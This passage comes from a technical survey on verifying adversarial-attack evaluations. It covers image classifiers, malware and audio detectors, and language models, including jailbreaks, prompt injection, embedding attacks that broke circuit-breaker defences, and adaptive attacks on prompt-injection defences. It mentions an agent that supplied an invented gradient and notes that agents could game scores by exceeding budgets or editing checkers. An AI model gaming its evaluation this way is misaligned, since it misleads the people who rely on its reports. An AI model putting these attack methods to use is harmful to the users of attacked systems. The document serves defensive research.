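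Replacing the readout can also remove the fault the test is supposed to find. If a defence makes the last layer difficult to attack, the new layer may not have that problem. Matching the range of the logits preserves only some of the original behaviour. Because the modified model has only one wrong class, there is also no choice of which class to target. The choice of target accounted for most of AutoPGD's nine-point overestimate on the Ding model, so the binarization test would probably not have revealed that error.

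Some attacks, such as AutoPGD with the DLR loss, need changes before they can run on a two-class model. Zimmermann and colleagues say that their test works with any type of attack, including those that transfer examples from another network. For a transfer attack, however, the evaluator would also have to train a matching two-class readout for the other network, because its original classes are unrelated to the planted example. Each such change makes the tested attack slightly less like the one used in the evaluation.

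Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. It is clearly not sufficient, because the planted example is a random pattern of pixel changes that a new readout has learned to recognise, and an attack that finds it may still miss the changes that make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Passing is necessary only if the test's difficulty is reasonable. Four attacks failed the test and still reduced robust accuracy substantially, so a failure is better treated as a strong reason to improve the attack than as proof that its result is wrong.

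On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues advise defence designers to develop their own active tests for the particular claims they make, and they don't present the binarization test as a universal standard. A defence based on random transformations, for example, might need a planted example that the modified model misclassifies under nearly every random draw. The advice is sensible, but a designer who writes both the defence and the test could overlook the same problem in both, so reviewers would need to examine the test as carefully as the attack.

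Zimmermann and colleagues have published a reference implementation and the code for their case studies. The repository had 18 stars and three forks on GitHub in April 2025, which suggests modest interest, although researchers can use code without starring or forking it.

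## Passive and active tests compared, error by error

Researchers have run passive and active tests on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, with conflicting results. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image produced recognisable objects, which suggested that the defence's gradients were usable. But in the active test, the attack used to measure the published robust accuracy missed about 40% of the planted adversarial examples.

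### A defence with conflicting results

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench at the time had a robust accuracy of 42.67%.

Their model copies the image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each copy, and classifies the whole stack. Readouts at many different layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest-scoring class gets zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the highest score from any layer is zero, and takes the third-highest score for each class. An attacker therefore has to raise the wrong class's score at several layers at once. The layer that supplies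 the third-highest score can also change whenever the image does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage, but it also makes the gradient keep switching from one layer to another.

They hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret, and they thought it very unlikely that CrossMax masked gradients. Zhang and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that robust models often have interpretable gradients but a model with interpretable gradients needn't be robust. Attacks on ME-Net, an earlier defence, had already produced interpretable changes even though its robustness was low.

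Two diagnostics supported their doubts. For the first, they plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of image space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the model's random choices made it much smoother but left a significant local minimum. Averaging over many random draws removed the large spikes but left small ones. This plot needs a known adversarial example, so an evaluator can't draw it for an image that every attack has failed on.

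The second was the active test, where the original attack scored 60%, far below the usual pass mark of 95%. Some of that shortfall may come from the test itself. The defence is random, so a planted example may not fool the modified model on every draw, and even a good attack might score below 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their own stronger attack scored, which would have shown how large this effect was. But the success of that attack against the defence shows that the original attack was too weak.

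The table gives the accuracy after each stage of that attack, on 100 images per dataset. Each stage in rows four to six builds on the stage in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then transfer the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
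| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Use a different loss, up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combine with a similar attack based on AutoPGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 is 62% rather than 72% because Zhang and colleagues trained their own models with the public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models.

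The fourth row is also a passive warning sign. Images made for the copy without CrossMax fooled the full defence much more often than images made for the defence itself, the opposite of what is expected. Passive testing could therefore have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to remove CrossMax. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein did, and described the method in a public comment on the paper in 2024.

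### An attack that was too strong

The first version of this re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), incorrectly reported even lower accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025) explains how he found the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the size of every perturbation, and got different results from those reported. He then read the original attack code.

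The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, PGD correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point, but each new round started from the previous round's output and treated that as the original. After n rounds, the image x⁽ⁿ⁾ could be this far from the true original x:

$$\|x^{(n)} - x\|_\infty \le n\,\varepsilon$$

When Fort ran the code, the perturbation was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One of the attack's images had a perturbation of 83/255, about ten times the budget. The limit after 20 rounds is 160/255, or 0.63, which is more than enough to turn any image plain grey. Near-zero accuracy at that size doesn't measure robustness at 8/255.

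Zhang confirmed the mistake by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly but said that the main conclusions still held and that robustness was "at most in the 15% range" (floriantramer.bsky.social, 2024). The corrected figures of 11% and 14% agree with that.

About two weeks before the corrected figures came out, Fort argued in his note that the defence was significantly more robust than the first re-evaluation had reported. He attacked a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, stayed within the budget, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That doesn't contradict the later figure of 14%, since both the model and the attack were different.

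He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count against the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same classes as the model, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two selected images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations were interpretable. His argument is an objection to the 8/255 threat model, and it would apply to the other models on the leaderboard too.

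### Checking the budget

Nearly all the faults described so far make a defence look stronger than it is, but an attack that exceeds the perturbation budget makes it look weaker. The measured accuracy is then not an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy. Tests for weak attacks can't detect this error, because exceeding the budget makes them easier to pass.

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues adopted is to split the work between two scripts. One runs the attack and saves the final images. The other loads those images, the original defence and the original data, and does nothing except evaluate. For each saved image x′ and its original x, the second script should confirm that

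$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon + \tau \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where τ is a tiny allowance for rounding, such as 0.000001. The original has to come straight from the dataset. In the faulty attack, every round would have passed this check against its own starting image.

Saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files can cause errors too, because these files round every pixel value to a whole brightness level. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of exactly eight levels, but a budget of 0.031 allows only 7.9, so rounding up to eight exceeds it. Rounding can also make an adversarial example stop fooling the model. Saving the unrounded numbers avoids both problems.

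Only the final image has to stay within the budget. The AutoPGD attack by Zhang and colleagues uses three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, then shrinks the perturbation to the permitted size. This helps it find promising directions. But if code fixes the last-step bug by keeping the first misclassified image, it will often keep one that is over the limit, so it should consider only the steps within the budget.

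The same measurements can detect an attack that uses too little of its perturbation budget. PGD with sign steps normally changes many pixels by the full ε, so if the largest change in a set of saved images is only a third of ε, the attack probably had too few steps or too small a step size.

Reclassifying the attacked images in a separate script also gives a randomised model a fresh random draw. In the paper by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack's two components reduced the best CIFAR-100 model's accuracy to 37.3%, but the headline figure was 48.2%, probably because it came from classifying the attacked images again afterwards. If so, about one image in nine fooled the model during the attack but not on the later draw, which is a sign that the attack hadn't averaged enough over the randomness.

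### Eight errors and the tests that catch them

The next table compares the tests on eight errors. "Experiment" means someone has observed the result in at least one evaluation, and "logic" means it follows from how the test works. I1 to I5 are the indicators from Pintor and colleagues.

| Error | Unbounded test | Another passive check | Active test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Often catches it (experiment) | I4, or doubling the steps (experiment) | Catches it if the attack can't reach the planted example (logic) |
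| Zero gradients | Catches it (experiment) | I1 (experiment) | Catches it unless the cause is in the layer that the test replaces (logic) |
| Randomness not averaged | Can miss it (experiment) | I2, or a plot of the loss (experiment) | Catches it (experiment) |
| Detector ignored | Catches it if rejected inputs don't count as successes (experiment) | I5 (logic) | Catches it if the evaluator runs both the regular and the inverted test (experiment) |
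| Predicted label used in place of the true one | Misses it (logic) | Look for images that the attack corrects (logic) | Misses it (experiment) |
| Batch normalisation not frozen | Probably misses it (logic) | Classify one image in two different batches (logic) | Catches it (experiment) |
| Last step returned | Usually misses it (logic) | I3 (experiment) | Catches it only if the attack finds the planted example and then leaves it (logic) |
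| Budget exceeded | Misses it (logic) | Measure the saved images (experiment) | Misses it unless the test measures the result (logic) |

Most of the experimental entries for the unbounded test come from the seven flawed evaluations that Pintor and colleagues re-ran. Their unbounded attack failed on all ten images for both defensive distillation and Deep Neural Rejection, on eight for "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", on four for k-winners-take-all and on three for ensemble diversity. It never failed on the random input transformations, although the attack on them was also faulty. They list no unbounded failure for JPEG compression. An attack with no gradient can hardly have succeeded there, so perhaps they didn't run the test.

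The passive test detected five cases out of seven, compared with eleven out of thirteen for the active test in the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues. The difference means very little with so few cases, and the two sets of defences share only k-winners-take-all, where both tests flagged the original attack.

Neither main test detects an attack that uses the predicted label instead of the true one, as in the evaluation of Sen and colleagues' ensemble. Both tests start from images that the model classifies correctly, for which the two labels are the same. A passive check finds the error easily, because an attack should never turn a wrong answer into a right one. An evaluator can list the images that the model got wrong before the attack and right afterwards. If the model is deterministic, any such image shows that the evaluation is at fault.

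Batch normalisation is equally simple to check. If the layers are still in training mode, the model's scores for an image depend on the other images in the batch. Classifying the same image in two different batches should give the same scores, apart from rounding.

The active test did flag this error in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence, with a score of 0.04, but possibly for more than one reason. With unfrozen layers, the features the new readout learned from may differ from those it receives during the attack, so the planted example may no longer be adversarial. The low score was still a correct alarm, but it isn't a clean measure of how often the attack missed an adversarial example that existed.

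The budget entry depends on how the evaluator implements the active test. Zimmermann and colleagues define success as finding an adversarial example within the allowed region. If the code checks only the modified model's label, an attack that goes outside that region gets a score that is too high.

### A distant target or an altered model

The unbounded test has a guaranteed target without changing the model, because the model already assigns other images to other classes. Those images can be far from the original, however. The active test changes the model to put a target inside the original budget.

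Randomness shows why the distance matters. Suppose a defence is noisy, so the gradient has the right sign for a given pixel only 52% of the time, independently at each step, and the attack uses steps of 2/255. Without a budget, the pixel moves an average of one net step in the right direction every 25 steps. It takes about 1,600 steps to move halfway across the pixel range, so an attack that runs that long will probably pass the unbounded test.

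With a budget of 8/255, the pixel has only nine possible positions, from four steps below its original value to four steps above. Clipping stops it at both ends, so the slow drift has nowhere to accumulate. Let p be the chance that the sign is right, and let r = p/(1 − p). In the long run each position is r times as likely as the one a step below it, and the pixel's average position, counted in steps in the useful direction, is

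$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_{k=-4}^{4} k\,r^{k}}{\sum_{k=-4}^{4} r^{k}}.$$

For p = 0.52 this is about 0.53 steps, or 13% of the budget, and running the attack longer doesn't improve it. If the model's response were linear, the attack would do only 13% of the damage the budget allows.

If the noise is roughly normal, averaging the gradient over 100 random draws at each step would raise p from 52% to about 69% and the average position to 80% of the budget. Taking enough steps of a quarter the size also raises the average position, to about 41% of the budget, even without averaging.

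This model is simplified, but it fits what happened to "Ensemble everything everywhere". The defence adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the perturbation budget of 8/255. An attack that can use the full pixel range could draw a cat that stands out from that noise, but a change of 8/255 is easily lost in it. The active test requires the attack to succeed at the smaller scale, where the published robust accuracy was measured.

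Active tests add uncertainty because they are run on an altered model. CrossMax works on the readouts' scores, so attacking it when there are two classes is a different problem from attacking it when there are ten or a hundred. Relying on a passed unbounded test means assuming that gradients which work over long distances also work over short ones, while relying on a passed active test means assuming that an attack which finds an artificial weakness would also find a natural one. The second assumption seems safer when the doubt concerns noisy or missing gradients, and less safe when the defence does something unusual in its final layers.

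### Cost and access

The number of passes through the network is a rough measure of how much compute each test takes. In the table, one gradient computation counts as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| Check | Forward passes per image | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and reclassifying saved images | 1 | Saved images, test data and the defence |
| I2, with 100 neighbours | 101 | The defence and its loss |
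| Square Attack with 5,000 queries | Up to 5,000 | The defence's outputs |
| Unbounded PGD with 3,200 steps | Up to 9,600 | The attack code and the defence |
| Active test with 1,001 points and 400 random draws | About 1,400, plus a rerun of the attack | The attack code and the defence's internal features |

How much the active test adds to an evaluation's compute depends on the attack. A 100-step PGD attack takes about 300 passes per image, and the test's preparation takes nearly five times as many. The strongest PGD attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", with 400 steps and 100 draws per step, takes about 120,000 passes, so the preparation adds little more than 1%. The unbounded run usually takes far fewer passes than its maximum because it can stop early.

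The two tests differ more clearly in human effort. An evaluator can set up the unbounded test by changing the budget and the number of steps. The active test requires finding the right layer, training a new readout for every image, adjusting the difficulty and sometimes rewriting the loss. Evaluators can reuse much of this work across ordinary classifiers, but it is hardest for unusual defences, where doubts about the attack are greatest.

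Both main tests also work on attacks that use no gradients, unlike the indicators I1 to I5.

### What a reviewer can use

A reviewer who has only the paper can't run either main test but can still make useful checks that need no code. These include comparing the results of attacks whose order of strength is known and looking for impossible values like those Carlini spotted in the Sabre paper.

Reviewers can also ask for results. An unbounded attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of steps and the step size, as is an active-test score without the random attack's score at the same difficulty. A file of attacked images is easier to judge because reviewers can check it with only the defence and the test data.

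Such a file would have been valuable in the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere". Schlarmann and colleagues commented on OpenReview, the public peer-review site, that the robustness evaluation was apparently invalid. In a post that floriantramer.bsky.social shared, Fort complained that people were also quoting the faulty re-evaluation there. Readers therefore found both a sound and an unsound criticism, with the same conclusion that the defence was much weaker than claimed. Measuring one batch of images would have shown which evaluation violated the attack's constraints.

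### How researchers use the tests now

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers run either kind of test, so examples are the only evidence of recent practice. Passive checks are easy to find. For example, *DRIFT* measured the length of the loss gradient on a sample of ImageNet images and found a median of 1.67, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72. It also compared the gradient with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in ten random directions, and the two agreed closely.

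This is good evidence that the code computes local slopes correctly. It is weaker evidence that an attack can follow them, because the comparison used the same random draw on both sides of each measurement, which removed much of the noise that would affect an attack. Correct slopes can also lead away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the earlier one-pixel example.

*Keep It Real* (2025) made better use of passive evidence. It studies defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. For the Hyperprior defence, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, compared with 78.73% without an attack and 48.76% under black-box PGD. Both comparisons are signs of masked gradients. Replacing the defence's gradient with one from a trained approximation reduced accuracy to 0.98%. For a second defence, which rebuilds images more realistically, white-box PGD was the strongest attack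 or close to it, except that the attack using the approximation sometimes did better at a perturbation size of 16/255.

The clearest recent use of the active test is by Zhang and colleagues, who were critics of the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues had instead hoped that designers would run the test on their own attacks before publishing.

### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents can now write attacks, and a failed attack by an agent is as hard to interpret as one by a person. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tested language models on 75 implementations of defences, 51 from real research code and 24 from teaching exercises that present published defences in simplified form. For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working version of the model, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 attacked images within the budget.

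The benchmark scores only the images, not how the agent made them, a separation that Zhang and colleagues also recommend. An agent therefore can't raise its score by miscounting its own successes. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Returning the images unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

The agents worked through four stages, each with its own check: running the model, making it differentiable, carrying out a one-step FGSM attack and extending that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11 (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only about 13% of the real defences.

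Those models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved a lot since, so the rates are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The types of failure are more informative. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that supplied an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. I1 would not flag this, because the gradient exists and isn't zero. The FGSM stage exposed it, and an active test should too. When gradients existed but were no use to the attack, the agents never found the right fix.

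None of the four stages is an unbounded run or an active test. The FGSM stage checks whether the gradient is useful on the real defence, so an agent's failure there could mean either a bad gradient or a robust model. Adding an active test at that point would help separate the two, and would cost little compared with the agents, which cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

Later work has moved mostly to language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that most defences against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data are still tested only against fixed, hand-written attacks, and that generated attacks often do much better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invent new attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. *Claudini* proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. It scores each algorithm on targets the agent has not seen, and lets people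 step in if the agent starts gaming its score. An agent rewarded for lowering a model's accuracy could do so by exceeding the perturbation budget, deliberately or through a bug like the one Fort found. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the program that checks the budget.

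## The same checks for malware, audio and language models

The unbounded test works for images because an attacker can turn any image into any other, and because the right label depends on the image. Malware doesn't meet the first condition, since an attacker who replaces a virus with a calculator program no longer has a virus. Language models often don't meet the second, because developers want them never to produce harmful text, whatever the input.

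### Malware has to keep working

An attack on a malware detector starts with a malicious program and tries to make the detector classify it as harmless. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues list four limits on such an attack in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019): which edits the attacker can make, what the program must still do, how plausible it must look to a human analyst, and which clean-up steps, such as removing dead code, the edits must survive. All four remain when an evaluator removes the perturbation budget, because none of them limits the size of the perturbation.

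Many detectors work on a list of numbers, φ(z), computed from a program z. The list might record which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evading program exists if two conditions hold. Some allowed change δ to the numbers must fool the detector, and for every allowed change there must be a valid edit T that produces exactly that change:

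$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z) + \delta$$

Images satisfy the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs generally don't satisfy it. Adding a call to a system function may also require valid parameters and imported code, which change other numbers in the list. The edited program then has the features φ(z) + δ + η, where η is the side effect, which the attacker usually can't calculate in advance.

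Against some detectors, even unlimited edits of the permitted kind can't succeed. Many attacks only add content, because deleting code might break the program. Suppose that a detector's malware score f never falls when a feature increases:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Adding content to a program can then never make it look less malicious. An attack could add a gigabyte of harmless code and still fail on every program that the detector had caught. Its success rate in an unbounded test should therefore be 0%, and any success would indicate a bug.

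*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) comes close to this in practice. It restricts the weights of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to non-negative values. An attack that added content got 95.4% of files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the restricted one. Some files probably still got through because MalConv first converts each byte into a list of numbers, called an embedding. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), this step breaks the guarantee even when the weights are non-negative. Enforcing the guarantee also lowered one malware classifier's detection rate over time by 13%, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019).

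An evaluator can restore the guaranteed target by dropping the requirement that the program still works. The attack may then rewrite every byte, so it can reach any harmless file of the same length, and it should succeed if the detector accepts at least one of them. This tests the attack's search but not the code that keeps programs working. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the requirement and show by some other means that an evading program exists.

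### One Android detector and one Windows detector

For a linear detector, a short calculation shows whether adding content can succeed. Pintor and colleagues tested their indicators on a detector of this kind, the Android malware classifier Drebin. Each feature x_j is 1 if an app contains a certain component and 0 if it doesn't, and the detector flags the app when its score is positive:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

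An attacker who may add k components should choose the k missing ones with the most negative weights. Suppose an app scores 2.0 and the most negative weights among its missing components are −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3. Four additions reduce the score to 0.2 and a fifth reduces it to −0.1, so the app needs five additions to evade detection. This answer is exact apart from side effects, and an evaluator can compare it with the attack's result for each app.

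Pintor and colleagues' attack left 58% of the malware detected when it could add five objects and none when it could add 25. No indicator fired at either budget. The researchers had good reason to expect this, since the detector is linear and so has the same gradient everywhere. Because the attack never failed with 25 objects, the five-object result is the more useful control. It shows that the indicators raised no false alarm even when the attack failed on most of the malware.

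The Windows evaluation triggered three indicators. Pintor and colleagues repeated Extend, an attack from *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio and colleagues, 2020) designed to change a program file without changing what the program does. They ran it against the detector MalConv on 100 malicious files. MalConv flagged all of the files before the attack and 26% of them afterwards.

I1, the indicator for unavailable gradients, fired, probably because of the sigmoid that converts MalConv's raw score into a probability. The sigmoid saturates when the model is very confident, as the cross-entropy loss does.

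I3, which detects discarded successes, fired for 12% of the files. If the attack had kept those successes, the share of malware still detected would have fallen from 26% to 14%. Pintor and colleagues recommend keeping them and using an approximate gradient for the sigmoid, but they report no results after either change, so the experiment doesn't show the full size of the error.

The unbounded test, I6, failed on three of ten files, which is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues say they left this indicator unchanged for malware, so the test presumably skipped the projection step that enforces the attack's limits. If that let the attack rewrite the whole file, it missed evading versions that it could have reached in all three cases. If the attack could still edit only certain parts of the file, those three programs might have had no evading version for it to find.

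Only I2, which compares the loss at an input with the loss at random neighbours, needed adapting. A byte of 65 isn't closer in meaning to 66 than to 200, so Pintor and colleagues sampled neighbours among MalConv's embeddings and converted them back to bytes.

### Audio keywords

Sound is much closer to images, because a digital recording is a list of values in a fixed range, say from −1 to 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attacker can turn every clip into silence, the equivalent of the plain grey image. A model that distinguishes four equally common words can then be right at most 25% of the time. With a budget of 2, the attacker can turn any clip into any other of the same length, so any model that gives at least two different answers must fall to zero accuracy.

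Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that recognises "up", "down", "left" and "right" with 99% accuracy. The network works on spectrograms, which record how strong each frequency is at each moment, and the attack changed those instead of the sound itself. A changed spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound, so they converted each one into a recording, computed a new spectrogram from it and checked that the network still misclassified the result.

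The attack took 200 steps of size 5, which could cover up to 20 times its ℓ2 budget of 50, so the steps were long enough. It reduced accuracy to zero and triggered no indicator. The indicators can therefore run on audio without modification, but this test doesn't show whether they would catch a faulty audio attack, because the attack worked and the network was undefended.

### Text usually has no budget to remove

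Research on attacks against language models focuses mainly on jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers have tried to prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone other than the attacker.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why neither has an equivalent of ε. Limiting the perturbation makes sense for images because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A rule against harmful output applies to every input, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

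The unbounded setting is therefore the normal one for language models, but it no longer guarantees that an attack can succeed. A model that refuses every request never produces harmful text, so no adversarial input exists for it. Such a model is useless, but it shows that an unbounded attack on a language model can fail without being faulty, unlike one on an image classifier. Some successes are also uninformative. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has supplied, which would reveal no new weakness even if it worked every time.

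Searching for an attack is harder too, because text is discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can swap one token for another but can't move a small distance between them. Gradient attacks have to find a promising direction in continuous numbers and then switch to a real token, which may have a quite different effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG, a well-known attack of this type, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, so even a check that just doubles the number of steps takes a lot of compute.

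Harmful output also has no exact test. An evaluator can check an image classifier by comparing two labels, but many text evaluations ask another language model to judge the response. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this approach. Many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's harmless, and attackers can also fool the judge.

A defence can look perfect just because it misses the same harmful responses as the judge. Suppose the judge detects 80% of harmful responses, and the defence blocks exactly those. The measured attack success rate is zero, although a fifth of the harmful responses get through. Checks on an attack's gradients or loss would not reveal this, so somebody has to read a sample of the responses that the judge labelled harmless.

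Reruns are also less reliable because companies often update their models without announcing it. If an attack succeeds more often after the evaluator doubles its length, the cause may be an update between the two runs.

### Test cases with solutions found by brute force

An evaluator can still confirm that an adversarial example exists by finding one before running the attack. Lucas and colleagues do this for images in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They choose one to six directions around an image and check a grid of points in that slice of the allowed region. With nine positions along each of six directions, the grid has at most 531,441 points. They then run PGD in the same slice. If the grid search finds an adversarial example and PGD finds none, PGD has failed.

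On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts succeeded on every image for which any of the methods had found an adversarial example. On k-winners-take-all, the defence with the very noisy loss, it succeeded on 91% of such images overall but only 83% in six dimensions, where the grid search missed none. This check leaves the model unchanged, like a passive test, but has a known target, like an active one. However, it can use only images that have an adversarial example in such a small slice.

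Carlini, Nasr and colleagues adapted the idea to text in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They first tried two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. Either the training had made Vicuna robust or the attacks were too weak, so the team built a set of test cases to find out which.

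They avoided having to define harm by asking for a particular rare token. Each test case starts with a short piece of text from Wikipedia. After "Barack", for example, a language model nearly always continues with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the text before "Barack" ends with an open one. The researchers put up to a million different token sequences in front of each piece of text, recorded how the model continued, and chose the least likely continuation as the target. At least one sequence is therefore known to produce the target, and an attack passes if it finds any sequence that does.

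They ran the tests on GPT-2, a small older model, because brute force was too expensive on larger ones. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. When the attacks did badly, the researchers gave them up to ten times as many. The table shows the pass rates:

| Tokens the attacker controls | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
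| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Each target had a prevalence of one in a million, so a million random sequences would hit it about 63% of the time. ARCA did much worse, although a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of queries.

These results show that both attacks miss solutions that exist, so their failure on Vicuna is poor evidence that Vicuna is robust, though the results don't show that it is vulnerable. The tests may also be harder than the original task. As with the binarization test, an attack can fail them and still break some models. On GPT-2, ARCA produced the toxic target 67% or 84% of the time, depending on where the attacker's tokens went, yet it passed only 11% of the test cases for the same model.

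The tests have an advantage over the binarization test, which plants an artificial weakness, because they leave the model unchanged and the solution is a real sequence of tokens. But the target is an unusual word rather than a harmful answer, and an attack that can make a model output a closing bracket may still be unable to make it answer a request it would normally refuse.

### Attacks on embeddings

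Another option is to loosen the attacker's limits until success becomes likely, as in an embedding attack. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, before processing it. In an embedding attack, the attacker sets these numbers directly, including to values that match no token. The search space is then continuous, so PGD-style attacks work much as they do on images.

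Every real token has an embedding, so anything an attacker can do with 20 tokens is also possible with 20 freely chosen embeddings. The best embedding attack is therefore at least as strong as the best text attack of the same length. If a text attack does better on the same model, the embedding attack is faulty.

Models that accept images allow a similar check. Mini GPT-4 converts an image into embeddings and feeds them to Vicuna alongside the text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* also attacked this model and two others through their image inputs, using PGD with an arbitrarily large budget and at most 500 steps. The attack produced the chosen toxic text every time, with average ℓ2 changes between 0.86 and 3.91. Vicuna's resistance to text attacks didn't extend to images. This doesn't prove that a successful text attack exists, because an image can produce embeddings that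 no text can.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used the looser setting to question a published defence called circuit breakers. This training method disrupts a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues, who designed it, had tested it with an embedding attack in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The attack succeeded on only 15.7% of harmful requests with a Mistral model and 9.6% with a Llama 3 model. Schwinn and Geisler found these low rates suspicious because unconstrained continuous attacks in other fields should succeed every time.

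They made three changes. First, they replaced ordinary gradient descent with steps that use only the sign of the gradient, the same fix that had worked on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". Second, they started the attack from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. When the attack started from x's, the model would produce the short target phrase and then continue with more x's, so the attack met its stated objective without getting a harmful answer. These two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7% without extra computation.

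Finally, they generated 20 responses during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful. Both success rates rose to 100%, partly because this rule is more generous. Extra tries help an attack here, as they do against randomised image models. The rule is reasonable because a real attacker can also try repeatedly, but the rates of 57.2% and 51.7% are the fairer comparison with the original results.

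Counting the best of 20 responses also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 20 harmless responses about 64% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand and found one response wrongly judged harmful, but other responses to the same request had broken the model. Of 20 responses that the judge had passed, they found three that were harmful. Judging errors therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the result.

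Schwinn and Geisler write that embedding attacks "can be used as a sanity check" and that researchers should be cautious about reporting high robustness to them. They also acknowledge that the expectation of 100% success may not carry over easily from image models. Their attack succeeded every time on three other models, so a success rate of 10% is a good reason to suspect the attack. But it doesn't create a contradiction the way it would for an unbounded attack on an image classifier, because nobody has proved that every language model has embeddings that make it produce harmful text.

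The method has limited value as a measure of real danger because people can set embeddings in an open model they have downloaded, but not in a model they use through a company's website.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues found that researchers commonly test language-model defences with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack that they haven't adapted to the defence. A fixed list has no loss curve, gradient or step size, so most of the passive tests can't be applied to it. An evaluator can still run the same list against the undefended model. If the prompts fail there too, their failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

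Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, choosing a method for each one and giving it plenty of computation. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the best results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
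| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
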